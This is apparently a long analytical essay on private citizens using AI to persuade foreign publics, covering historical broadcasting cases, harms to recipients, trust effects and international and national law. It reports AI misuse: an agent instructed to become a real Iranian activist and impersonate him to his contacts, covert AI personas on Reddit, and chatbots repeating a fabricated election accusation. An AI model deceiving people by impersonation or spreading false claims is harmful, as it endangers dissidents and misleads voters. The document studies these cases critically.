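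The polling firm International Research Associates interviewed about a thousand refugees in Austria. Nearly all said they had expected help from the West, and about three in four had expected military help. The interviews don't prove that the station gave them the idea, because American politicians had talked for years about "liberating" eastern Europe, and no researcher compared people who had listened with people who had not. People who fled may also have had higher hopes than people who stayed. But Griffith's figures don't rule out the station's influence, because 16 bad scripts out of 308 may have been enough, especially if word of mouth turned a hint of help into a promise.

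The woman in Lisbon could cause the same harm without knowing it. Suppose a Russian asks her chatbot whether a protest next Saturday is safe, or whether many people will come. A chatbot instructed to persuade may well give an encouraging but false answer, since about a fifth of the claims in the British experiments were inaccurate. Griffith could at least read the scripts afterwards, but nobody will read 7,500 private conversations in Russian unless the woman arranges for it.

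Governments can also punish people just for receiving a message or passing it on. North Korea's 2020 law against "reactionary ideology and culture" allows years of forced labour for people who watch or keep South Korean films, and death for people who distribute them in quantity. The UN human rights office reported in 2025 that North Korea had executed people for distributing foreign television dramas. Some balloons carry devices for copying memory cards, which help one card reach many viewers but can expose those who share copies to the harsher penalties for distribution.

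In Russia, it can be a crime to repeat a foreigner's text about the war, though not to read it. In March 2022 Russia introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about its armed forces. That month the Polish group Squad303 was helping volunteers send millions of texts to Russian phones, and police in Moscow were stopping people in the street to look through their messages. Deleting a text may not protect the recipient, because Russian law requires phone companies to store message content for up to six months.

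Sending money in response to a foreign letter is riskier than writing back. In 2024 a Russian court convicted Ksenia Karelina, a dual Russian-American citizen, of treason for donating about $50 to a charity that helps Ukraine, and sentenced her to 12 years in prison. Russia released her in a prisoner exchange the next year. A foreign letter with a donation link could expose a reader who donates to similar charges.

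Some campaigns endanger people who neither send nor read the messages. An employee of a South Korean nonprofit launched a balloon carrying the personal data of 131 defectors towards North Korea. In October 2026 a government commission fined the organisation 7 million won, about $5,400 (Kim, 2026, *Nonprofit fined after defector data found in balloon launched toward North Korea*). Many defectors have relatives in the North, whom officials there could punish. AI campaigns create a similar risk whenever somebody uploads a list of contacts, and a chatbot that remembers conversations compiles such a list automatically.

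### Messages that cross no airspace

The worst incidents in Cuba and Korea involved objects that soldiers could shoot at, including the planes whose occupants Cuba killed. An AI-written message doesn't enter anyone's airspace, and a government can block it quietly. Russia filtered Squad303's texts and isn't known to have retaliated against Poland for them. This is weak evidence because the two governments were already very hostile to each other in 2022. Still, a government that can block a message without anyone noticing has less need to make a show of force than one whose citizens can see balloons overhead.

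Broadcasts have provoked violence even though they send nothing physical across a border. In August 2015, South Korea resumed its loudspeaker broadcasts after a land mine injured two of its soldiers. North Korea threatened to attack the loudspeakers and then fired shells across the border, and South Korea fired back. In 1981, a bomb damaged Radio Free Europe's headquarters in Munich and injured several of its staff. Romania's communist government had hired the terrorist known as Carlos the Jackal to carry out the attack. These were state broadcasters, but a private person running a campaign from abroad could also be attacked, at home.

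In August 2025 the Danish public broadcaster DR reported that at least three American men with ties to President Trump were trying to build support in Greenland for breaking with Denmark. Greenland is a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom, and Trump had said repeatedly that he wanted it for the United States. One of the men had reportedly drawn up a list of Greenlanders who were friendly to Trump and collected the names of opponents. DR did not name the men and could not establish whether they were acting on their own or on orders.

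Denmark's foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, summoned the head of the American embassy. US officials replied that their government does not control or direct what private citizens do, while a White House official said the Danes needed to "calm down". The dispute went no further than a protest, and Denmark had every reason not to escalate against an ally. But the Danish government protested before anybody had publicly established who was behind the campaign, and Trump's own statements about Greenland made it hard to believe the campaign was purely private. If a private Russian had done the same thing, Denmark would probably have been even slower to accept that the Russian state was not involved.

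AI makes it harder to trace the sender. Investigators of the South Korean drone flights had wreckage, a launch site and a named company to work from, and they identified the people who flew the drones within weeks. President Lee could then make a statement that Pyongyang was willing to accept. Anthropic could read what the French advertising agency had asked Claude to write, but still could not tell who had paid for the agency's articles siding with Congo against Rwanda. Rwandan officials, who could see only the articles, might easily have concluded that Congo's government had paid for them.

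One person using AI can now run hundreds of accounts that write fluently in the local language, so a private campaign can look like the work of an intelligence service. Clumsy translation used to be a clue that the sender was an amateur. Even a government that wants to disown such a campaign may be unable to find the person responsible, so its denial is no more credible than one from a government that ran the campaign itself.

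The number of senders matters as well. Suppose each campaign has the same small chance p of causing a serious incident, and there are n unconnected campaigns. The chance of at least one incident is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each campaign has a one in a thousand chance of drawing in governments, the risk that at least one does so is about 1% for ten campaigns and about 63% for a thousand. The one in a thousand figure is invented, and the chance per campaign would probably fall as campaigns multiplied, because a government that sees foreign messages every day has less reason to treat any one of them as a deliberate provocation. Even so, in the Korean case one group of activists was enough to undo a pause that both governments could have used.

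On this evidence, AI messages are less likely than balloons or planes to lead to shooting, but more likely to cause a government to blame the wrong party. Posing as locals increases that risk, while an open letter avoids most of it. If the woman in Lisbon signs her real name and city, Russian officials can check that she exists, though they will also know where to find her, and the Portuguese government can truthfully deny involvement.

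## Effects on trust

A foreign campaign can make people trust each other less without changing their opinions. People who learn of a covert campaign may doubt true messages, sincere foreigners, fellow citizens they meet online, or election results. Researchers have run experiments on doubts about true messages and elections, but the evidence on trust in sincere foreigners and fellow citizens online is mostly incidents and the complaints that followed.

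### Locals who were not local

The secret AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView belonged to researchers at the University of Zurich. The researchers posted from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, and team members reviewed the AI-written comments before posting them, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. They posted more than a thousand comments. The invented personas included a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

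The experiment nearly fits the definition of private cross-border persuasion, since most of the forum's members presumably live outside Switzerland, but the team wanted to measure persuasion and was not promoting a cause. PC Gamer reported that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. That figure is hard to check because the researchers decided not to publish their results.

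An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the project, whose stated subject was whether AI could reduce political polarisation (Ho, 2025). The university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The researchers argued that the benefits outweighed the risks. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" (The Express Tribune, *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*), and the company prepared legal demands. The forum's moderators wrote that "people do not come here to discuss their views with AI" (Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025).

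Nobody surveyed the forum's members before and after, so the effect on their trust is unknown. A real survivor of sexual assault who tells her story there might be harmed, because readers now have good reason to wonder whether she exists.

X, formerly Twitter, exposed fake locals on a much larger scale in November 2025, when it began to show where each account is based. The new page also shows how many times an account has changed its username and how it connects to X, according to Indicator. Within days, users found that prominent accounts supporting President Trump were run from Thailand, Nigeria and eastern Europe. TheWrap's *Prominent MAGA Accounts Exposed as Foreign-Run* also mentions foreign-run accounts on the pro-Russian, pro-Iranian, pro-Palestinian and pro-Israeli sides. NewsGuard, a firm that tracks online falsehoods, told Fortune (2025) that some of the supposed Americans had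 been leading spreaders of misleading claims, such as the claim that Democrats had bribed the moderators of a 2024 presidential debate.

Many of these people may have been after money. X shares revenue with popular accounts (Axios, *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S*, 2025), so someone abroad can earn a living by posing as an angry American without caring who wins. If so, these accounts are the largest recorded group of private individuals posing as locals, and AI companies' published lists of campaigns would omit most of them.

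The labels are only a rough guide. An American on a long stay in Bangkok may look foreign, and a foreigner can use a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, to look American. The Iranian state operators Anthropic caught had used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get their Claude accounts. The labels could have raised trust in the accounts that turned out to be where they claimed, or lowered trust in everybody. A researcher could test this by showing people the same posts with and without the label, then asking how much they trust other accounts on the site. No such test seems to have been published.

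### The copied activist

Being fooled online can be dangerous in Iran. People linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, had an AI agent clone a real activist's personal Telegram account. Anthropic reports that they told the agent in Persian that it was now this man and had it read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

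The operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. At least four of the people involved worked for the movement's official media, but a private foreigner could imitate anyone who has posted enough in public.

People who oppose a repressive government can't ask the authorities to confirm each other's identity, so they rely on knowing how a friend writes, what he jokes about and whom he knows. An AI agent that has read 8,400 of his posts can imitate much of that. If his contacts find out about the agent, they have to work out which conversations were real and what they gave away. Police who got hold of the archive would have a list of opponents and their private opinions.

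A simple calculation shows why a few impersonators do more damage among dissidents than on Reddit. Suppose answering a message brings a benefit b if the sender is genuine and a loss c if the sender is fake, and the chance of a fake is q. Answering is worth it when:

(1 − q) × b > q × c, which means q < b / (b + c)

On Reddit, being fooled by a fake account may be about as bad as a good conversation is good, so people should keep talking to strangers until half of them are fake. If the risk is arrest, and arrest is 99 times as bad as the conversation is good, they should stop when one message in 100 is fake. These numbers are invented, but people should stop much sooner whenever the possible loss is much larger than the benefit. A few impersonations could therefore be enough to silence a dissident network, which is what the government wants.

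### Real dissenters taken for fakes

Iranians have reason to distrust political posts from strangers on any side, because a real citizen's complaint about the government looks much like a fake one. The exiles made animated AI characters presented as average Iranians, while Iranian state bodies disguised their own hashtag campaigns as the work of ordinary citizens, according to Anthropic. A commercial surveillance firm had Claude write posts for invented people, some supporting the government and others opposing it, though Anthropic caught this before anyone seems to have used them.

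Governments can use real cases of foreign persuasion to discredit critics as foreign agents or bots. The Bangladeshi operator called student protest leaders foreign agents, and the operator in the Chinese operation that tried to recruit informants in Syria planned to portray Uyghur journalists abroad as a foreign front. Officials can make these accusations without evidence, but the accusations are easier to believe when people have heard of a real case. Legal scholars call this the liar's dividend: once people know that convincing fakes exist, it is easier to dismiss something real as fake.

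The exiles' campaign also replaced the slogan of the 2022 protests, "Woman, Life, Freedom", with the exile movement's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". An official who wanted to attribute the protests to the exiles could now point to accounts the exiles actually ran.

The 500 AI characters in the Lisbon example carry the same risk. If Russian investigators expose them, officials can suggest that any Russian who posts against the war is another of her characters, and this would be true in 500 cases. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones's experiments in China showed that open criticism from a rival country can make people more defensive, which is some evidence that foreign involvement harms local campaigners. Exposed deception would probably be more useful to officials than open criticism, but no experiment has compared the two.

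### A fake accusation in Texas

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video in which a man claiming to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Independent researchers linked the video, which was probably AI-generated, to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers.

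The video used the name of a real person, who says that the man on screen is not him, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026). Another video used pictures of a former intern to attack Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that the intern called the claims attributed to her "completely made up", and that copies of the videos were still online a week after the Texas one appeared.

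People who tried to check the Texas story could end up more misled. The morning after the video appeared, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard asked them about it. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. For the first few hours, chatbots could find hardly any reliable information, so their answers drew on the false claim. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or just benefited from them.

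Lawfare describes an earlier NewsGuard test in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites a third of the time. A private citizen could also put a false story online before anyone has written a reliable account, though few could get 850,000 views for it.

Foreigners made only some of the fakes in this race. PolitiFact (2026) describes AI-made advertisements against Talarico from the group Citizens for Sanity. Any loss of trust among Texans therefore has several causes, and nobody has measured how much of it the foreign fakes caused. The damage may also extend to people outside the race, since the next student with a true complaint about a politician will have to convince an audience that remembers this false one.

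### Warnings and true information

Warning people about fakes can make them doubt true information too. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024), 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw a mock Facebook page with either two ordinary posts or two posts meant to combat misinformation. The posts meant to combat misinformation were fact-checks, tips for spotting false or biased news, or news stories about the problem. Participants then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

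Nearly all the interventions lowered belief in false claims in the United States, but most also lowered belief in true ones. Fact-checks did best, reducing belief in false claims by about 0.35 points on the researchers' scale and in true claims by at most about 0.11. News stories that described misinformation without reporting how common it is reduced belief in false claims by 0.14 and in true claims by 0.13. In Poland, such stories made people worse at telling true claims from false ones. The effects in Hong Kong were too small to distinguish from zero.

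Most people see far more true claims than false ones, so reducing belief in both equally does more harm than good. If 95 of every 100 claims were true (an invented figure), the news stories would reduce total belief in true claims about 17 times as much as in false ones.

When Hoes and colleagues questioned the Americans again a week later, however, both the benefit and the harm had gone. Most interventions also left trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions unchanged. A single warning therefore does little lasting harm, but the experiment didn't test the effect of seeing warnings every day for months before an election.

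### Confidence in elections

The largest measured losses of trust come from the experiment in which a foreign endorsement divided Americans by party. Its 2,948 participants read about an imaginary 2024 presidential election (Tomz and Weeks, 2019, *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections*). In some versions China, Turkey or Pakistan backed the winner, and in others no foreign country got involved.

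When a foreign country endorsed the Republican or threatened consequences if he lost, Democrats' confidence in the result and American democracy fell by 22 to 45 points. Their confidence hardly moved when the country did the same for the Democrat. Republicans reacted in much the same way. Disappointment at losing can't fully explain the fall, because the study also varied who won in the versions without interference.

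Participants disapproved of a foreign country spreading damaging information about a candidate almost as much when the information was true as when it was false. When the country stayed out, 5% of participants disapproved of its behaviour. Disapproval rose by 81 percentage points when it spread lies and by 75 when it spread damaging information that was true.

The results may overstate how much a private campaign would affect trust. Participants read, stated as fact, that a government had interfered. With a private campaign, a private person would be responsible, and people would argue about whether any interference had happened. Still, the cases in the previous section suggest that many people would assume a government was involved.

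News of cyberattacks seems to lower trust in elections among supporters of both parties. Schneier reports this finding in *Cyberattacks Shake Voters' Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party*, and according to Georgia Tech, it comes from a survey of more than 3,000 voters during the 2024 presidential race. Tomz and Weeks, by contrast, found a partisan split in responses to endorsements and threats, perhaps because an endorsement helps one side while an attack on the voting system could affect anybody's vote.

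A private citizen's persuasion may change voters' opinions, but it doesn't alter the vote count. Protect Democracy's *Foreign interference in American elections, explained* (2026) stresses this difference and notes that bipartisan intelligence assessments have consistently found no altered votes in American federal elections. People who hear only that foreigners "interfered" may still conclude that the count was wrong.

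Facts about how officials run elections can restore some confidence in them. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) found that information about election security raised confidence among Americans and Brazilians. In the first American experiment, 75.4% of those who got the information said Joe Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020, compared with 71.8% of those who did not.

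That information came with a warning that others might spread false claims, so Carey and colleagues ran another American experiment to separate the effects of the two. Confidence rose detectably only among people who got the facts without the warning, but the warning did help people tell true statements about fraud from false ones.

The gains in trust are small and may not hold outside surveys. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* found that exposing false rumours in advance raised confidence in the national election by 0.19 on a ten-point scale. During the 2024 election, a real information campaign aimed at conservative voters in Texas raised neither turnout nor general confidence, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, although similar messages had done well in survey experiments.

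### Do covert campaigns spoil things for sincere strangers?

No experiment has measured whether hearing about covert campaigns makes people trust sincere foreigners less. The closest result is that Americans trusted a chatbot less when they thought it was Chinese, and it persuaded them about equally well anyway. The worry about sincere foreigners therefore rests mainly on an argument that treats the credibility of strangers as a commons, like a pasture that everyone can use and nobody owns:

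1. Readers can't tell a sincere stranger from a covert campaigner.
2. They therefore believe every stranger to the extent that they think strangers are usually sincere.
3. Each covert campaign gains a little influence by posing as a sincere stranger.
4. The loss of credibility falls on all strangers together, so the campaigner bears almost none of it.
5. Covert campaigns therefore keep coming after they have done more harm than good, and sincere strangers lose credibility without having done anything wrong.

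A simple model shows how this works. Suppose N sincere strangers and k fake ones each write one letter, and readers give every letter a weight equal to the share of letters that are sincere:

weight = N / (N + k)

With 1,000 sincere writers and no fakes, each letter has a weight of 1. One operator with 500 fake characters reduces each letter's weight to 0.67. The operator gains 333 letters' worth of influence, all of it from the sincere writers. The table shows the effect of adding more operators, each with 500 characters.

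| Fake letters | Fakes readers know about | Weight of each letter | Influence left to the 1,000 sincere writers | Influence per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1,000 | None |
| 500 | 500 | 0.67 | 667 | 333 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.17 | 167 | 83 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 0.80 | 800 | 400 |

When ten operators join in and readers know about all the fakes, the sincere writers keep a sixth of their influence. The operators also do worse than one operator would alone, but each still gains by taking part. This problem is much worse with AI than it was with human letter-writers, because one person can now add 500 fakes.

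The claim that readers can't tell strangers apart is true of most text, but a sincere foreigner can offer proof of who they are. A reader can look up the woman in Lisbon, call her, or ask a journalist to visit her, though many won't make the effort. The claim that readers judge strangers as a group is plausible but untested. Even if it is true, the experiment with the Chinese label suggests that lower trust may not mean less persuasion.

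Covert campaigns may also gain less than the argument assumes, since most of those on record reached few readers. This doesn't help sincere writers much, because an expected gain or a paying client is enough reason to run a campaign.

The most serious objection is that most campaigns go unseen. Of the eight campaigns that Anthropic rated for reach, four got a 1 or a 2 out of 6. Readers who never hear of a campaign have no reason to distrust anybody because of it. In the last row of the table, readers know about only one fake in 20, so sincere writers keep 80% of their influence. But each operator does better too, because readers believe more of the fake letters.

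The objection holds for small failed campaigns, but it leaves out publicity. The Zurich researchers posted about a thousand comments on one forum, and newspapers in several countries covered them. X exposed many accounts posing as Americans over one weekend, and people who had never read their posts learned about them. How much a campaign reduces trust therefore depends less on how many people it reached than on how many hear about it later. News coverage can also make fakes seem more common than they are, which in the model would give a sincere letter less weight than the real number of fakes justifies.

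Damage to the general public's trust is plausible but unmeasured, and it may fade as quickly as the effect of warnings did. The case for damage is much stronger in small groups, such as the impersonated activist's contacts. They are likely to hear about an impersonation because it concerns people they know, and a single case is enough to make them careful. Damage can also continue long after a campaign ends. Communist state media used the CIA's funding of Radio Free Europe against the station for decades.

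## Laws and company rules now in force

Almost no law forbids a private person from trying to persuade the public of another country. International law mainly governs what states may do to each other, and national laws tend to cover narrower matters, such as spending money on an election or working secretly for a foreign government. The rules of AI companies and social networks apply to private people more directly, and sometimes forbid honest campaigns as well as covert ones.

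### Why international law mostly misses private people

Governments that complain about foreign propaganda often invoke non-intervention, the rule against coercing another state in matters it may decide for itself. The International Court of Justice (1986) explained the rule in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States, which had armed and trained a rebel force, the contras. The court held that these matters include choices such as a country's political system and foreign policy, and that intervention in them is wrongful when it uses coercion.

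This rule doesn't cover the woman in Lisbon, both because she isn't a state and because a Russian can throw her letter away. Deception is a harder case. In 2021 the German government took the position that a state's disinformation could break the rule if it deliberately incited unrest that seriously disrupted an election. A deceived voter still makes the choice, though one could argue that people who vote on false information haven't chosen freely. A rule broad enough to cover that kind of deception would outlaw much of what governments have broadcast for a century. Under either reading, the rule would bind only states.

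The court also ruled that a friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua did not forbid every unfriendly act, but it found that mining Nicaragua's harbours and attacking its ports and oil installations undermined the whole spirit of the treaty. A government that merely lets its citizens send unfriendly letters abroad faces much less legal risk.

Sometimes a private act counts legally as the act of a state. The Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, set out when this happens. They are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily. Three of them matter most here:

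- **Article 7** covers officials who act in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders.
- **Article 8** covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- **Article 11** covers private acts that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. After Iran's leader endorsed the students who had seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice treated the occupation as Iran's act.

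Control is hard to prove. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had funded, armed and trained the contras, but the court did not attribute their abuses to it because nobody had shown that it controlled the particular operations. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct, including writing a manual on psychological operations for the contras.

By that reasoning, paying most of Radio Free Europe's costs would not have made every Hungarian broadcast of 1956 an act of the United States. A claimant would have had to show that the CIA directed the broadcasts in question, and the worst of them broke the station's own rules.

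Article 7 is a bigger problem for South Korea. Its inquiry into the drone flights over the North concluded that the officials involved had acted without authorisation. That is no defence if an intelligence officer used his position to help the flyers, though the state isn't responsible if he acted only as a private accomplice. Because President Lee expressed regret, neither government had to settle in which capacity the officer acted.

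The distinction determines how a government may lawfully retaliate. If another state has broken international law, the injured government may suspend some obligations to that state until the breach stops. If a private person sent the message and their government broke no duty of its own, the injured government may not suspend its obligations. It can still protest, expel diplomats or refuse visas, because these acts are unfriendly but lawful.

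Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, the main human rights treaty on speech, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". Governments may restrict this freedom by law where necessary for reasons such as national security, public order or the rights of others. Russia and both Koreas are parties, so when Russia filters foreign texts about the war, it has to justify this as a limit on its own citizens' right to receive them. It is less clear that Russia owes the woman in Lisbon anything, since she doesn't live under its authority. She does live under Portugal's, so Portugal would need a good reason to stop her writing.

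Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit war propaganda by law. In 1983 the UN's Human Rights Committee interpreted this as covering propaganda that threatens or leads to aggression, but not arguments for self-defence. A letter opposing an invasion is clearly not covered. A foreigner urging Russians to invade another country might be, but could be punished only under a national law. The United States ratified the covenant with a reservation that it would not restrict free speech to comply with Article 20.

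### Must a government stop its own citizens?

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state must prevent private people on its territory from sending hostile propaganda abroad. In *Revolutionary Activities by Private Persons against Foreign States* (1928), Hersch Lauterpacht, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, described how one state's right to exist in peace conflicts with its neighbour's right to exclusive authority over its own territory when revolutionaries plot against the first state from the second. He also warned that disgust at propaganda by governments might distort lawyers' judgment of private people.

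Van Dyke (1940), in *The Responsibility of States for International Propaganda*, concludes that a government must not spread hostile propaganda in a friendly country but, unless a treaty says otherwise, need not stop private people from doing so. He reviewed treaties, the laws of 51 countries and diplomatic disputes going back to the French Revolution. He lists Lauterpacht among the writers who rejected state responsibility for private propaganda.

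Governments had often demanded more than this. In its ultimatum of July 1914, Austria-Hungary told Serbia to prosecute private people who spread propaganda against it. Serbia largely agreed, and neither government cited international law on the point. In 1911 Mexico protested that Francisco Madero was sending revolutionary propaganda across the border from Texas. The US secretary of state answered that merely writing or speaking for a revolution "does not constitute an offense against the law of nations".

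A closer precedent for the Korean balloons dates from 1928, when Prince Carol of Romania was in Britain and apparently planned to send aeroplanes home with copies of a manifesto calling for his return to the throne. The British government asked him to leave, though Van Dyke thinks its reasons were probably political rather than legal.

Garcia-Mora (1960), in *International Responsibility for Subversive Activities and Hostile Propaganda by Private Persons*, argues the opposite case:

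1. Every state has a right to the peaceful enjoyment of its own institutions.
2. A neighbour must use its territory in a way that respects this right.
3. Private subversion launched from that territory endangers the right.
4. The neighbour must therefore prevent it, whoever is responsible.

Much depends on the third step. Garcia-Mora treats plots and propaganda together, although an armed band crossing a border endangers a government in a way that a leaflet usually doesn't. He also puts peace above the overthrow of tyrants, partly because he thinks modern states are too strong for popular revolutions to succeed. But such revolutions succeeded in Eastern Europe in 1989. He concedes that customary law before the Second World War imposed no such duty, so much of his argument is about what the law ought to be.

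Some treaties do impose the duty. In an 1801 agreement, France and Russia each promised not to let its subjects correspond with the other's "internal enemies", which would have covered the woman in Lisbon.

### The 1936 broadcasting convention

The main treaty of this kind still in force is the *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*, which governments agreed on in Geneva in September 1936. The parties must stop broadcasts from their territory that incite the people of any territory to acts "incompatible with the internal order or the security" of another party. They must also prevent broadcasts that incite war against another party, and stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through claims that the broadcaster knows, or ought to know, are false. The treaty also covers private stations, because governments must write these duties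 into the stations' licences.

About 30 states remain bound by the *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*, according to the United Nations' official list of parties. They include Russia, India, Brazil, Egypt, Switzerland, Ireland, Estonia and Latvia. The Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain gave notice to leave between 1982 and 1985. France said its new broadcasting law seemed incompatible with the treaty. The United States, China, Ukraine, Portugal and the two Koreas are not on the list.

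The parties owe these duties only to each other, so Russia has to stop broadcasts that incite disorder in Latvia but owes Ukraine nothing under the treaty. Even Latvia would struggle to enforce the treaty, because Russia does not accept arbitration without its consent and has reserved the right to take any measures to protect its interests. The treaty did not restrict Radio Free Europe's transmitters in West Germany and Portugal, because neither country had joined.

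If the woman moved from Lisbon to Dublin and made radio programmes urging Russians to blockade recruitment offices, the treaty would require Ireland to stop her. It wouldn't prohibit her letters, text messages or private chats with an AI, because these aren't broadcasts. It's less clear whether the treaty covers a video posted online for anyone to watch, since its drafters had only radio in mind.

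### South Korea's leaflet laws

South Korea has tried to stop its citizens from persuading a foreign public. In December 2020 its parliament voted 187 to 0 to ban sending leaflets, goods or money across the border to the North, and also restricted loudspeaker broadcasts (JURIST's *South Korea parliament approves bill prohibiting launching of propaganda leaflets across border* (2020)). The maximum penalty was a three-year prison sentence or a 30 million won fine, then about $27,000 (DW's *South Korea bans dropping anti-Pyongyang leaflets* (2020)). The ban took effect in March 2021.

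In September 2023 the Constitutional Court struck down the ban, seven to two. The majority accepted that protecting people near the border was a proper aim, but considered criminal punishment an excessive restriction on freedom of expression when the police could deal with dangerous launches as they arose. In 2024 the unification ministry cited this ruling as the government's reason for not holding the activists back. The same ministry had promoted the ban four years earlier, as a reporter complained in Asia Business Daily's *'Leaflets to North Korea' Undermined by a Half-Hearted Response*.

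President Lee's government has since restricted the launches without banning the leaflets themselves. On 2 December 2025 parliament amended the Aviation Safety Act to forbid all unmanned free balloons in no-fly zones (Adnkronos' *North Korea, Seoul bans balloon launches in no-fly zones* (2025)). These zones include the border area, so the change effectively makes the large leaflet balloons illegal there, according to Lokmat Times (2025). Less than two weeks later, parliament gave the police power to intervene in launches (The Korea Times' *Nat'l Assembly passes bill allowing police to intervene in anti-NK leaflet launches* (2025)).

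The aviation rule applies to a balloon whatever it carries, so it is harder to attack as censorship than the 2020 law, which punished people for sending leaflets. A court might still look at the rule's purpose, since the ministry said openly that it would help end the leaflet launches. *The Case for South Korea Prohibiting Anti-North Korean Leaflet Launches*, an opinion article in The Diplomat, had proposed going further by treating leaflets as a breach of national security, possibly with permits issued by the military.

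The aviation rules don't apply to the bottles that activists send by sea, or to online conversations. But South Koreans must normally report contact with North Koreans to their government in advance, so a South Korean who set up an AI chatbot for North Koreans could still break the law.

### What other countries forbid

**United States.** Federal law bars foreigners, other than permanent residents, from spending money to influence American elections at any level. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa, challenged the ban because he wanted to donate to candidates and hand out flyers in Central Park supporting President Obama. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a three-judge court upheld the ban, reasoning that a country may exclude foreign citizens from the process of governing itself. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2012 without an opinion.

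The judges read the ban narrowly, to cover money spent on expressly urging people to vote for or against a candidate but not on arguing about issues. So a foreigner may pay for a flyer that opposes a war, but not for one that tells Americans to vote out a senator who supports it. The judges left open whether Congress could ban the first kind of flyer too.

The law also regulates spending rather than speech. Federal Election Commission rules exempt volunteers' unpaid work and most unpaid political activity that individuals carry out online, so a Briton who emailed Ohio voters from a free account might spend nothing that the law counts. With AI, the same person could write to every voter in the state, and it isn't clear at what point the cost of the software would become illegal spending.

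The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political work inside the United States for a foreign principal to register and label their material. The principal can be a private person or company abroad as well as a government. If the woman in Lisbon hired a publicist in Washington to campaign for her, the publicist might have to register. She would not, because she would not be acting as anyone's agent. In February 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments, so people running a private campaign are unlikely to be prosecuted under it.

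**United Kingdom.** The National Security Act 2023 created an offence of foreign interference, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. To commit it, a person must use a prohibited method, such as coercion or misrepresentation, and intend a harmful effect, such as interfering in how people take part in British politics. They must also act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one.

Misrepresentation includes lying about one's identity, so it covers posing as a local. It doesn't cover an open letter unless the letter misleads in some other way. The wording about benefiting a foreign power also extends the offence to some private people. Someone who ran fake British accounts to help a foreign government could commit the offence without ever speaking to one of its officials, but someone who ran them to promote vegetarianism could not.

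**European Union.** The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It requires labels that show who paid for a political advertisement, and it covers messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or a law. In the three months before a vote, advertising firms may not sell political advertising services to most sponsors from outside the EU. Meta and Google responded to the regulation by withdrawing political advertising from the EU, so foreigners cannot buy it from them even when the regulation would allow it. The regulation does not cover unpaid opinions that people express in a personal capacity.

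Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Developers must also mark AI-generated material in a way that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI to write published text on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

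The act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving developers of existing systems more time to comply with the marking requirement. The duties for users do not apply to someone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity.

The woman in Lisbon may well count as a personal user, and a private letter may not count as published. If she also put the letter on a website and the act did apply, she could not easily rely on the exception for human review, because she can't read Russian. Her note that software translated the letter would probably satisfy the act anyway.

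European data protection law is a bigger problem for her. It applies to anyone based in the EU who handles personal data, even if the people it describes live in Russia. It exempts purely household activity, but writing to 10,000 strangers is unlikely to qualify. She would need a lawful reason to hold the recipients' addresses and would have to tell them where she got the addresses. If she recorded which Russians opposed the war, she would be storing political opinions, which the law protects more strictly. Squad303's 20 million phone numbers raise the same issue. South Korea has already used its own privacy law to fine the nonprofit whose balloon carried defectors' data (Kim).

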